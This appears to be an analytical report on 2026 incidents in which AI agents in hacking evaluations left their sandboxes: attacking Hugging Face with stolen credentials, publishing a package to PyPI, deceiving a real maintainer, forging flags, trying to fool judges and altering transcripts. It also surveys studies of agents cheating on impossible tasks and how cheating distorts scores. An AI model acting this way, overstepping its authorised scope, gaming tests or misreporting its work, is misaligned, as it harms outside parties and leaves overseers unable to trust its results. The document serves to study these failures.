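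*The Troy Moment* (2026), an experiment with impossible tasks, distinguishes agents that stop, ask someone, reinterpret the rule, or carry on until they take a forbidden shortcut. What an agent does depends partly on the model and partly on its instructions. Evaluators often don't know that they have set an impossible task.

### Why hard benchmarks contain impossible tasks

Wang and colleagues built many ExploitGym tasks from automated bug reports. Each report includes an input that makes a program misbehave. This proves that the program has a flaw, but not that an attacker can use the flaw to take control. The designers knew that some of the Linux kernel tasks had a solution because people had already exploited those flaws, but they had no such proof for many of the others. The agent that founded the main message board concluded that the flaw in its target program could never reveal the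 flag, because the program threw away the only data the flaw could affect.

Keeping only the tasks with a known solution would have removed many of the hardest ones, because writing an exploit is difficult even for experts. Wang and colleagues also see an advantage in tasks without a known solution, because a model is less likely to have memorized an answer that nobody has published.

An evaluator can't establish that a task is impossible by watching agents fail, although one working exploit proves that it is solvable. After 30 independent failures, the agent's true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, it could still be about 3%. Neither limit applies to a stronger model.

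ExploitGym's results show that a task can be solvable even when every model tested fails it. In the tests published in May 2026, the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, leaving 659 unsolved. OpenAI reported in August that only 198 tasks remained unsolved by every model in its internal tests. Most of the tasks left unsolved in May were therefore probably solvable, but too hard for the models or too long for the time limit. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was still finding new exploits well after two hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes.

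The two counts aren't fully comparable, because a success in May also needed a judge's approval. The difference in scoring also matters for the designers' estimate, reported by Wijk and colleagues, that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the named flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's tests left unsolved. If the estimate is right, agents must have captured at least 70 or so flags by another route, such as a different flaw in the same program. OpenAI's July scoring would not have distinguished these from flags captured through the named flaw. The estimate could also be too high.

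OpenAI attributes the July incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and lists the impossible tasks among those events. The tasks themselves should not have been a surprise, because the ExploitGym paper had warned in May that some flaws might be unexploitable, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI.

### Missing files and wrong instructions

A task can also become impossible by accident. The OpenAI agent that tried to get online on May 8 was completing a spreadsheet that linked to Google Drive files, which the agent could not open without internet access. The agent that left a note on the package server four days later was missing a protein database.

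On May 13, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same database. This one did have internet access, through a service that OpenAI controlled. After public searches failed, the agent guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face and searched for the file there, using a credential that one of the site's users had accidentally made public. This happened two months before the July attack, and internet access did not prevent it because the agent still could not get the file.

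OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure an agent can solve every one as intended. Broken tasks may do more lasting damage in training than in an evaluation, because training can reward the workaround. It did so with the agent that took over a machine to change a post's update time.

AISI reports that in a number of runs of its July test, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that every solution required going out of scope. Chaos Labs says the prompt marked the intended entry point as off limits. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI had sometimes sent agents into the newer, harder range with instructions meant for the older one. These accounts are consistent, since instructions for the wrong range could easily list the wrong machines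 as off limits.

The same reader quotes a line from AISI's prompt instructing agents not to give up if their first approach failed. If the quotation is accurate, AISI told some agents to keep trying a task that the rest of the prompt made look impossible.

AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models toward more transgressive methods, although some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI's public summary doesn't report how many of the 122 runs, or of the 10 out-of-bounds runs, had the faulty prompt, so it is unclear whether the error made going out of bounds more common.

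Even with correct instructions, a task may still be too hard for an agent. The reader on Schneier's site notes that in every run where Mythos 5 went out of bounds, it failed to capture the flag. An agent that can't find the intended solution may behave much like one given an unsolvable task.

### What the message board figures show

The 198 tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests made up 22% of ExploitGym, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 7% came from the 700 tasks that at least one model had solved. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives the relative chance that a task came up:

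(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one, but that ratio depends on a small number of solved tasks. If OpenAI counted each task once, the board covered at most 213 tasks, because 93% of a larger number would exceed 198. At most 15 of them were solved, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably, though the association would still be very strong.

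OpenAI concludes that these difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading its models to probe their sandboxes. That is plausible, but the ratio doesn't prove it. Agents ask for help with the tasks they are stuck on, and in the board's first hours many were asking for help with legitimate solutions. Hard tasks would have dominated the discussion even if they hadn't made any agent more willing to cheat. OpenAI also hasn't published how many agents it assigned to each task. If it ran the unsolved tasks more often or gave them larger budgets, they would come up more often for that reason too.

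A stuck agent also keeps running, so it has longer to come across the board. If this explains the difference, the impossible task is still a cause. But a shorter time limit would then remove most of the difference, which it would not do if impossible tasks also made agents more willing to break rules.

The agents' transcripts provide more direct evidence. The founder's first message on the board asked for ideas and named both the problem and its flaw, so the impossible task clearly led at least this agent to ask for help. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to compare similar agents on solvable and unsolvable tasks, or keep an impossible task the same and change one condition around it.

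### Experiments with impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible on purpose by altering the tests that check the code so that they contradicted the task's written description. The tasks came from two established sets: LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. In one version, the researchers changed a single expected answer, for example so that a test required 3 where the correct answer was 2. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so no ordinary program could pass both.

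The models had instructions to follow the description and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore had to come from a shortcut, such as rewriting the test or writing code that recognized it and returned the expected answer. To make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers removed any whose tests still passed with either the original correct solution or an unchanged program.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. The researchers measured these rates using instructions they had already refined to discourage cheating. Letting the models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while their success on the original, solvable tasks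 rose from 80% to 83%.

*ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025 only on programming. More recent experiments use other kinds of work or newer models. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three office jobs that they could complete only by breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records below a size limit, but the records it was not allowed to delete, which were under a legal hold, exceeded the limit on their own. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

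This study also varies the pressure to finish while keeping the task the same, a comparison missing from Irregular's tests. In one condition, the researchers added a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and their software prompted it to keep going, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop short of the goal. The share of runs with a violation doubled from 29% to 58% across four models. The comparison may understate the effect of such prompts, since the agents' standard software already encouraged them to finish.

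Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could submit honest code that failed the test or report the fault. Of those working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This is close to a controlled test of the effect OpenAI's message board might have had.

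The main changes that researchers made, and their effects on cheating or rule-breaking, were:

| Study | Change to the set-up | Models | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | instruction to stop and explain flawed tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | the same instruction | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | a way to hand the task to a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
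| Zhong and colleagues | the same option | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Lee and colleagues | repeated prompts to finish | four models | 29% | 58% |
| Lee and colleagues | a user who asks for reasons instead of expressing trust | three open-weight models | 65% | 42% |
| Vaid | a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 44% |
| Vaid | a teammate's accepted cheat instead of honest work | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 94% |

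A sentence or two in the instructions can move the same model from almost always cheating on an impossible task to almost never doing so. *ImpossibleBench* also found a much smaller effect on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones.

The model matters too. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

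Pressure may affect agents partly by changing how they interpret rules. In a case study in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents under time pressure found that they could not meet their goal within a firm constraint and gradually came to describe the constraint as negotiable. Without the urgent wording, they explained that no permitted option existed and stopped.

Other agents' failures can add to the pressure to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. In another, an honest teammate's warning about the faulty test cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Rejecting the cheats worked less well. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Similarly, agents on OpenAI's board kept looking for ways to cheat even though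 they expected a judge to disqualify them.

### Permission to give up

Zhong and colleagues gave the models a phrase to submit if they found an error in the task, and submitting it ended the run at once. This greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, agents could also stop at any time, but the software kept prompting them to continue. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an exit works only if the agent knows about it and the scaffold lets it stop. In Anthropic's January incident, Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the scaffold kept it running.

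An option to stop is harder to offer in a hacking test because the agent can't easily tell whether its task is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, a model can compare the description with the tests and see the contradiction. An ExploitGym agent has to judge whether a complicated flaw can be exploited at all, and it may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, which averaged 67 minutes.

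Other agents in the tests by Wang and colleagues made the same judgment and then searched the program for a different flaw. If they had stopped early, the tests would have missed the hacking ability that those searches revealed. Zhong and colleagues found that their exit option reduced the models' performance relatively little on the original, solvable programming tasks. It could well reduce performance more in a hacking test, where giving up too soon is already a common reason for a low score.

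## Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then took part anyway. Other agents misjudged their situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed it had permission to break in, while Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

An agent can know it is out of bounds only if it recognizes that a system is real and that nobody has authorized an attack on it. Evaluators gave their agents very different amounts of help in recognizing these facts.

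### What the evaluators told the agents

OpenAI's instructions were the strictest. An ExploitGym agent was allowed to use only one named flaw against one target program, and Wijk and colleagues found that the wording made this clear. Agents could tell that the rule excluded Hugging Face without a list of forbidden companies. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

An agent could plausibly have seen asking other agents for help as harmless, but not attacking a company's servers. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident, the requests for help, with groups of 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which could not finish their tasks. The set-up listed a message board and had no rule against messaging, and stuck agents asked for help there. When the set-up listed a software mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

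Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, did not list which systems were in scope, and left the choice of method open. The false statement about the internet was probably worse than saying nothing, because an agent that believed it would conclude that any website it could reach was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that it was online.

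AISI's agents knew they had internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents' prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI meant everything outside the range to be off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet and did not forbid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

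A list of forbidden systems can create a loophole if an agent treats everything else as allowed. When researchers later questioned Mythos 5 about its target, fewer than 1% of its answers used this reasoning, so the loophole is unlikely to explain much of what happened.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agents also tried to fool the judge, which suggests that they understood the rule, since they would have had no reason to disguise methods they thought were allowed.

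Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognized that another was uploading malicious datasets and decided to stay out of the attack. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to request access but asked the message board first, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

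The agent that vetoed the polite email had also found the stolen credentials and the first way to read Hugging Face's files. It could recognize and respect an ethical limit, but it didn't apply that limit to the break-in.

No agent tried to warn a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

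The evidence shows that at least some agents recognized they were out of scope. The share of the 700 attackers that did is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to look for this recognition in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

### The Claude models at Irregular

For its September assessment, Anthropic read what its models had written and paused the recorded runs at many points to ask the model questions. It also replayed key moments with changed evidence to see whether the model would act differently.

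*Claude Opus 4.7* said in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company. In 75%, it also said it had authorization. It reasoned that the site must belong to the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional company's name. But when Anthropic asked it to weigh the possibilities, its estimates of the chance that the company was unrelated to the exercise averaged 25%. The question may have prompted this doubt, since the model raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays where nobody asked about it.

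Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on evidence that the target was real. It acted against the company's site in 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record that showed a business several years old left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A site banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those actions only read information. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

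*Claude Mythos 5* briefly concluded, correctly, that it was on the real internet. It noticed that PyPI's protection against bots resembled the real thing, and wrote that publishing its package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it didn't recognize the certificates, the digital credentials that identify websites, even though they were genuine. It also thought the 2026 dates on the systems showed that the environment was staged, when the year was in fact 2026.

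Anthropic showed each output from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, but during the run the original model had clearly interpreted them as real only 1% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model often didn't address whether the outputs were real. Still, the original model described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation, so it did more than overlook the evidence.

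The agent also acknowledged a possible real-world impact less often as the run went on. It did so in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to publishing the package, but in close to 0% by the time it published it, although the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown.

In another replay, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in about 11% of cases, and in 88% when the signs of a real system were stronger. But it continued to act outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way. Its behavior did change when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

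*The internal research model* took more care, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was a sealed replica. Some evidence supported this, such as a missing public file store and implausibly fast replies. But a separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence indicated a real system, compared with 31% in the original run.

This model's conduct did depend on what it believed about its target. In replays of the moment when it recognized a real company, it rarely backed off, and it never did when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning by stating that the company was real, the model always backed off. It also seemed reluctant to look for other targets. When it had a clear way to abandon a broken task, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its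 original target was gone.

| Model | What it said about its targets | Evidence against a simple misunderstanding | What made it stop in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | a real company that was part of the exercise | gave a 25% chance that the company was unrelated | a note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | simulated | copies judged 79% of the same outputs real | an unambiguous statement that the host was live |
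| Internal research model | simulated, until it recognized a company | copies judged 66% of the same evidence real | a statement in its own reasoning that the company was real |
| Early Opus 4.6 | part of the exercise | considered an unrelated target in 1% of its reasoning passages | – |

Anthropic has examined the early Opus 4.6 less closely. This model never described its environment as simulated, and when questioned, it always said it had permission.

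Newer models did not do steadily better in this comparison. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the first three models that Anthropic disclosed, judged its surroundings more accurately than Mythos 5. The research model, the newest, took the question most seriously but still reached the wrong answer in 75% of replays of its deliberation.

### The attack on a real maintainer

In August, AISI said that its evidence about what Mythos 5 believed was mixed, and that it could not be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. The model had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues later tested whether it would have stopped if it had known its actions were real.

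The researchers simulated restarts of the run using Mythos 5's own summary of its work from just before it submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, then let the model continue. In separate tests, they asked it about the same situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model might give less weight to its own summary than to an evaluator's instruction, but these summaries left little doubt about the maintainer.

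Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that the models used to claim the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise called for attacking the maintainer.

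All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue its task. Less capable Claude models used fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", meaning the desired conclusion shapes how the model reads the evidence. Anthropic independently reached a similar view of the PyPI run, calling the model's reasoning biased.

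Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Why realism makes the boundary harder to see

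A cyber range is most useful if it resembles a real network, so designers fill it with believable companies, employees and websites. Anthropic noted in July that a realistic target is not clear evidence that an agent has left the exercise. A range can also contain copies of public services, so even a familiar website might be an imitation.

Some parts of an environment can also be real while others are staged. In one simulated run based on the AISI incident, Mythos 5 noted that it was on public GitHub and that another user was real, but presumed that the discussion it wanted to tamper with was staged. An agent that checks only whether it is in a test will miss this distinction, because a test can connect it to real people.

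*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that if evaluators do not reliably enforce the boundary, the difference between a real and a simulated target may mean little to the agent in practice. This argument fits the runs at Irregular, where the same commands worked on both. It explains less about AISI's most serious run, in which a member of the public warned that the agent's code was malware and the agent denied it.

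Models also sometimes suspect a simulation during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models showed such awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. An agent that is willing to cause harm whenever it decides its surroundings are fake could therefore cause harm in real work.

### What recorded reasoning can show

If an agent writes that an action is out of scope and then does it, this is good evidence that it had the relevant information. If it doesn't write this, that is weaker evidence that it lacked the information, because models do not write down everything that affects their choices. In the runs where models continued the attack on AISI's simulated maintainer, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have missed the danger or noticed it without writing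 about it.

Mythos 5's answers to direct questions vary too much to be read as reports of a fixed belief. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

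A model's own summaries can make a guess look like a fact. The summary from AISI's run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, so the model would read its earlier assumption as fact. When Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in their experiments, Mythos 5 still attacked, so the labels may have reinforced the mistake but were not necessary for the attack.

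Replays avoid some of these problems because they test what changes the model's actions. If a false belief were the main reason for an attack, correcting it should usually end the attack. It did for the research model when the correction appeared in the model's own reasoning. For Mythos 5, strong evidence changed its statements much more than its actions, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation explains little of its conduct.

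Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, there were signs that the model also represented it as real. The tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Operational failure or alignment failure?

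In July, Anthropic judged what happened to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because of Claude's instructions. Claude had followed an instruction to attack, and the evaluators had wrongly told it that it was offline. Anthropic thought the models' mistaken belief was "arguably" reasonable and found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own.

Some outside commentators took a similar view. Fortune (2026) quoted one as saying that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that the phrase "AI went rogue" misses what happened at AISI, which he attributed to goal-seeking. Willison found AISI's outcome unsurprising and also pointed to the set-up.

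By September, Anthropic had become the clearest advocate of the opposing view, writing that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and partly to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also describe AISI's most serious run as an alignment failure. *AI Safety* (2026) goes further and argues that in many of the incidents the agents sensed they were doing something bad and rationalized it.

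In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A later experiment weakens that defense. For its September assessment, Anthropic built simulated tasks that stated the scope but could not be solved within it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, which shows that unclear scope was not the whole problem. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true, so their rate may not apply to real systems.

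The cause of the bias is unclear. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training progressed. That counts against the idea that the training tasks directly rewarded it.

The conclusion differs by incident. The case for an alignment failure is strongest in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had a clear rule, got past their isolation, and in many cases wrote that they were out of scope. OpenAI's shared package server gave them the opportunity, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

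The missing scope statement was a large part of the problem for Opus 4.7, because clear evidence that it lacked permission nearly always stopped it from doing more than reading. Opus 4.7 was still reckless to delete a user's account at a company it knew was real. Mythos 5 was more responsible for its attack through PyPI, because it dismissed warnings it could understand. The research model came closer to making an honest mistake, although it too interpreted the evidence in favor of continuing. The early Opus 4.6 has the best excuse of the four, because a fault in Anthropic's scaffold kept it running after it tried to quit.

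Willison is right that AISI's set-up made trouble foreseeable, but a model can still be responsible for a foreseeable failure. Mythos 5 didn't need to be told that GitHub was off limits to recognize a problem with inventing people to deceive a maintainer. The lack of rules from AISI is a better excuse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which mainly misused outside accounts and services while trying to get into the range.

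OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular are harder to judge because neither company has published the reasoning behind the attacks. OpenAI says its model mistook a real website for part of the simulation. Anthropic said much the same about its own models in July, before it had tested whether that belief explained what they did.

So far, the most detailed evidence about what these agents knew comes from Anthropic, which built the Claude models, and AISI, which ran the July test. METR has not finished its reviews of their cases.

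## Do these practices distort the capability score?

A score overstates a model's skill if the model passes by cheating, and understates it if the model spends its whole run on a shortcut that fails. Refusals and tight limits also lower scores. A single published score can contain all of these errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### How often cheating earns a pass

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched the logs of its past coding and hacking tests in 2025 for passes that agents got by cheating. Several AI reviewers read each log, along with a list of known cheats for that benchmark, the original score and details of the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating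 had produced a pass.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish solution contamination, where an agent obtains information that gives the answer away, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They treat all their figures as minimums:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
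| SWE-bench Verified | looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | crashed the server without using the named flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are tiny, but the distortion can be concentrated in a few tasks. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws, and CAISI's audit covered only 15 of its tasks, so a loophole in one task could change a model's score by almost 7 percentage points. CAISI found that several models had used loopholes in the same few tasks. One of these models was GPT-4o, which is weak by current standards. It flooded a server with data until the server stopped responding.

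Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and none guessed correctly.

AISI's audit, published in July 2026, covers newer models but counts attempts to cheat instead of passes. An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, and AISI tested the monitor against cheats that people had already identified. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheats. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran each of five models 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview,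 which works out to 67 and 37 runs respectively.

If all 67 attempts to cheat had worked and nobody had noticed, they would have raised GPT-5.4's pass rate by at most 14 percentage points. The effect on published results was probably much smaller, because AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes and knows of no cheat that its review missed. But it doesn't report pre-review scores, so the size of the correction is unknown.

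Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace this work. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

### Scores that come out too low

Refusals can make a model score below its ability, though the published numbers are small. GLM-5.1 declined 23 ExploitGym tasks and solved only 4, so in principle it could have solved more tasks among those it declined than it did among those it attempted. But because it solved so few, it would probably have failed most of the 23.

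Time limits matter more for strong models. Wang and colleagues report that between 24% and 36% of the ExploitGym runs by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hit the two-hour limit. Some of those agents might have succeeded with another hour.

Cheating can also end a run early, as it did for some of the OpenAI agents that risked their own tasks to help the others. Wijk and colleagues describe one that tried a risky reset when another agent urged it to, and its transcript ends right afterwards. A second agent agreed to stop its run early for an experiment, although it had a very large budget left.

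Failures like these are not evidence that an agent couldn't hack its target. But they may have had little effect on the overall score, because most of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had solved.

### Should a shortcut count as a pass?

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks. An agent passes 60 of them, and a review finds that it used an unintended route in 12. The evaluator can report three different scores:

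| Treatment of the 12 | Score | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 60 of 100, or 60% | the agent would have solved all 12 properly, or the route doesn't matter |
| Count them as failures | 48 of 100, or 48% | the agent would have solved none of them properly |
| Drop them | 48 of 88, or 54.5% | the agent would have done as well on these 12 as on the other 88 |

With the shortcuts closed, the agent would have scored 48 + 12*q* percent, where *q* is the share of the 12 shortcut tasks that it would have solved properly. Counting the shortcuts as passes sets *q* to 1, counting them as failures sets it to 0, and dropping the tasks sets it to about 0.545. That last value is probably too generous, because agents tend to cheat on tasks they are stuck on, and dropping those tasks leaves an easier test.

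The score could even exceed 60%. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 failed runs, the agent used up its budget on shortcuts that didn't work, and that it would otherwise have solved 3 of those tasks. Without the shortcuts, its score would be 51 + 12*q* percent, or as much as 63%.

An evaluator can estimate *q* by closing the shortcuts and rerunning the 12 tasks. If a rerun isn't possible, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare and having the scoring system mark them as failures when it is common. A fifth of the passes in this example came from shortcuts, which I would call common, so I would report 48%. Counting these runs as failures removes the reward for cheating, but it understates the capability of an agent that cheated on tasks it could have solved.

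Whether shortcuts count as passes also affects comparisons between models. If they do, a second agent that solves the same 48 tasks properly but takes no shortcuts finishes 12 points behind. CAISI's *Background* raises this fairness problem and argues that a shortcut undermines the measurement even if the model didn't understand that it was breaking a rule.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

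This choice changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tested the model on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

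| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

The differences are so large because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of these tasks. Counting those attempts as successes produced an estimate far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

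Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6 and lower than Mythos, according to Transformer. That ranking may partly reflect how often each model cheats. METR thinks the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the tasks can also affect the cheating rate, so rewording them might change the score even if the model's ability stays the same.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own results. The tasks were software tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in hacking tests.

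### What a flag alone can show

ExploitGym's published results show how much difference the judge makes:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

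Counting flags alone would have raised GPT-5.5's score from 13% of the benchmark to 23% and cut Mythos Preview's lead over it from 37 tasks to 16. The order of the models would hardly change, but the share of flags that counted varies so much that an evaluator can't correct a flag count by subtracting a standard percentage.

Judges also make mistakes, but probably few. Only the less accurate of the two judges scored the runs by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In the comparison with human experts, it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used a different flaw and made no other errors. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted.

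OpenAI did not run a judge in July, and its agents had learned to generate the flags themselves. A score based only on flags could therefore have reached 100% without any working exploits.

There is some evidence that this did not happen. OpenAI still listed 198 tasks as unsolved in August, although agents had discussed many of them on the board. Perhaps the agents held the flags back because they expected a judge to reject them. Their runs may also have ended before they submitted anything, or OpenAI may have left those runs out of its count.

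OpenAI says it aims to measure whether a model can exploit the flaw itself. By that standard, a flag count from July would be an upper limit on the successes in those runs and would not be directly comparable with the judged results from May.

OpenAI could have a judge read the logs afterwards, but the judge would need logs the agents had not altered. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered transcripts. Both accounts could be right if the graders use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, the alterations the investigators found were too small to have changed many verdicts.

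### What an unintended success shows

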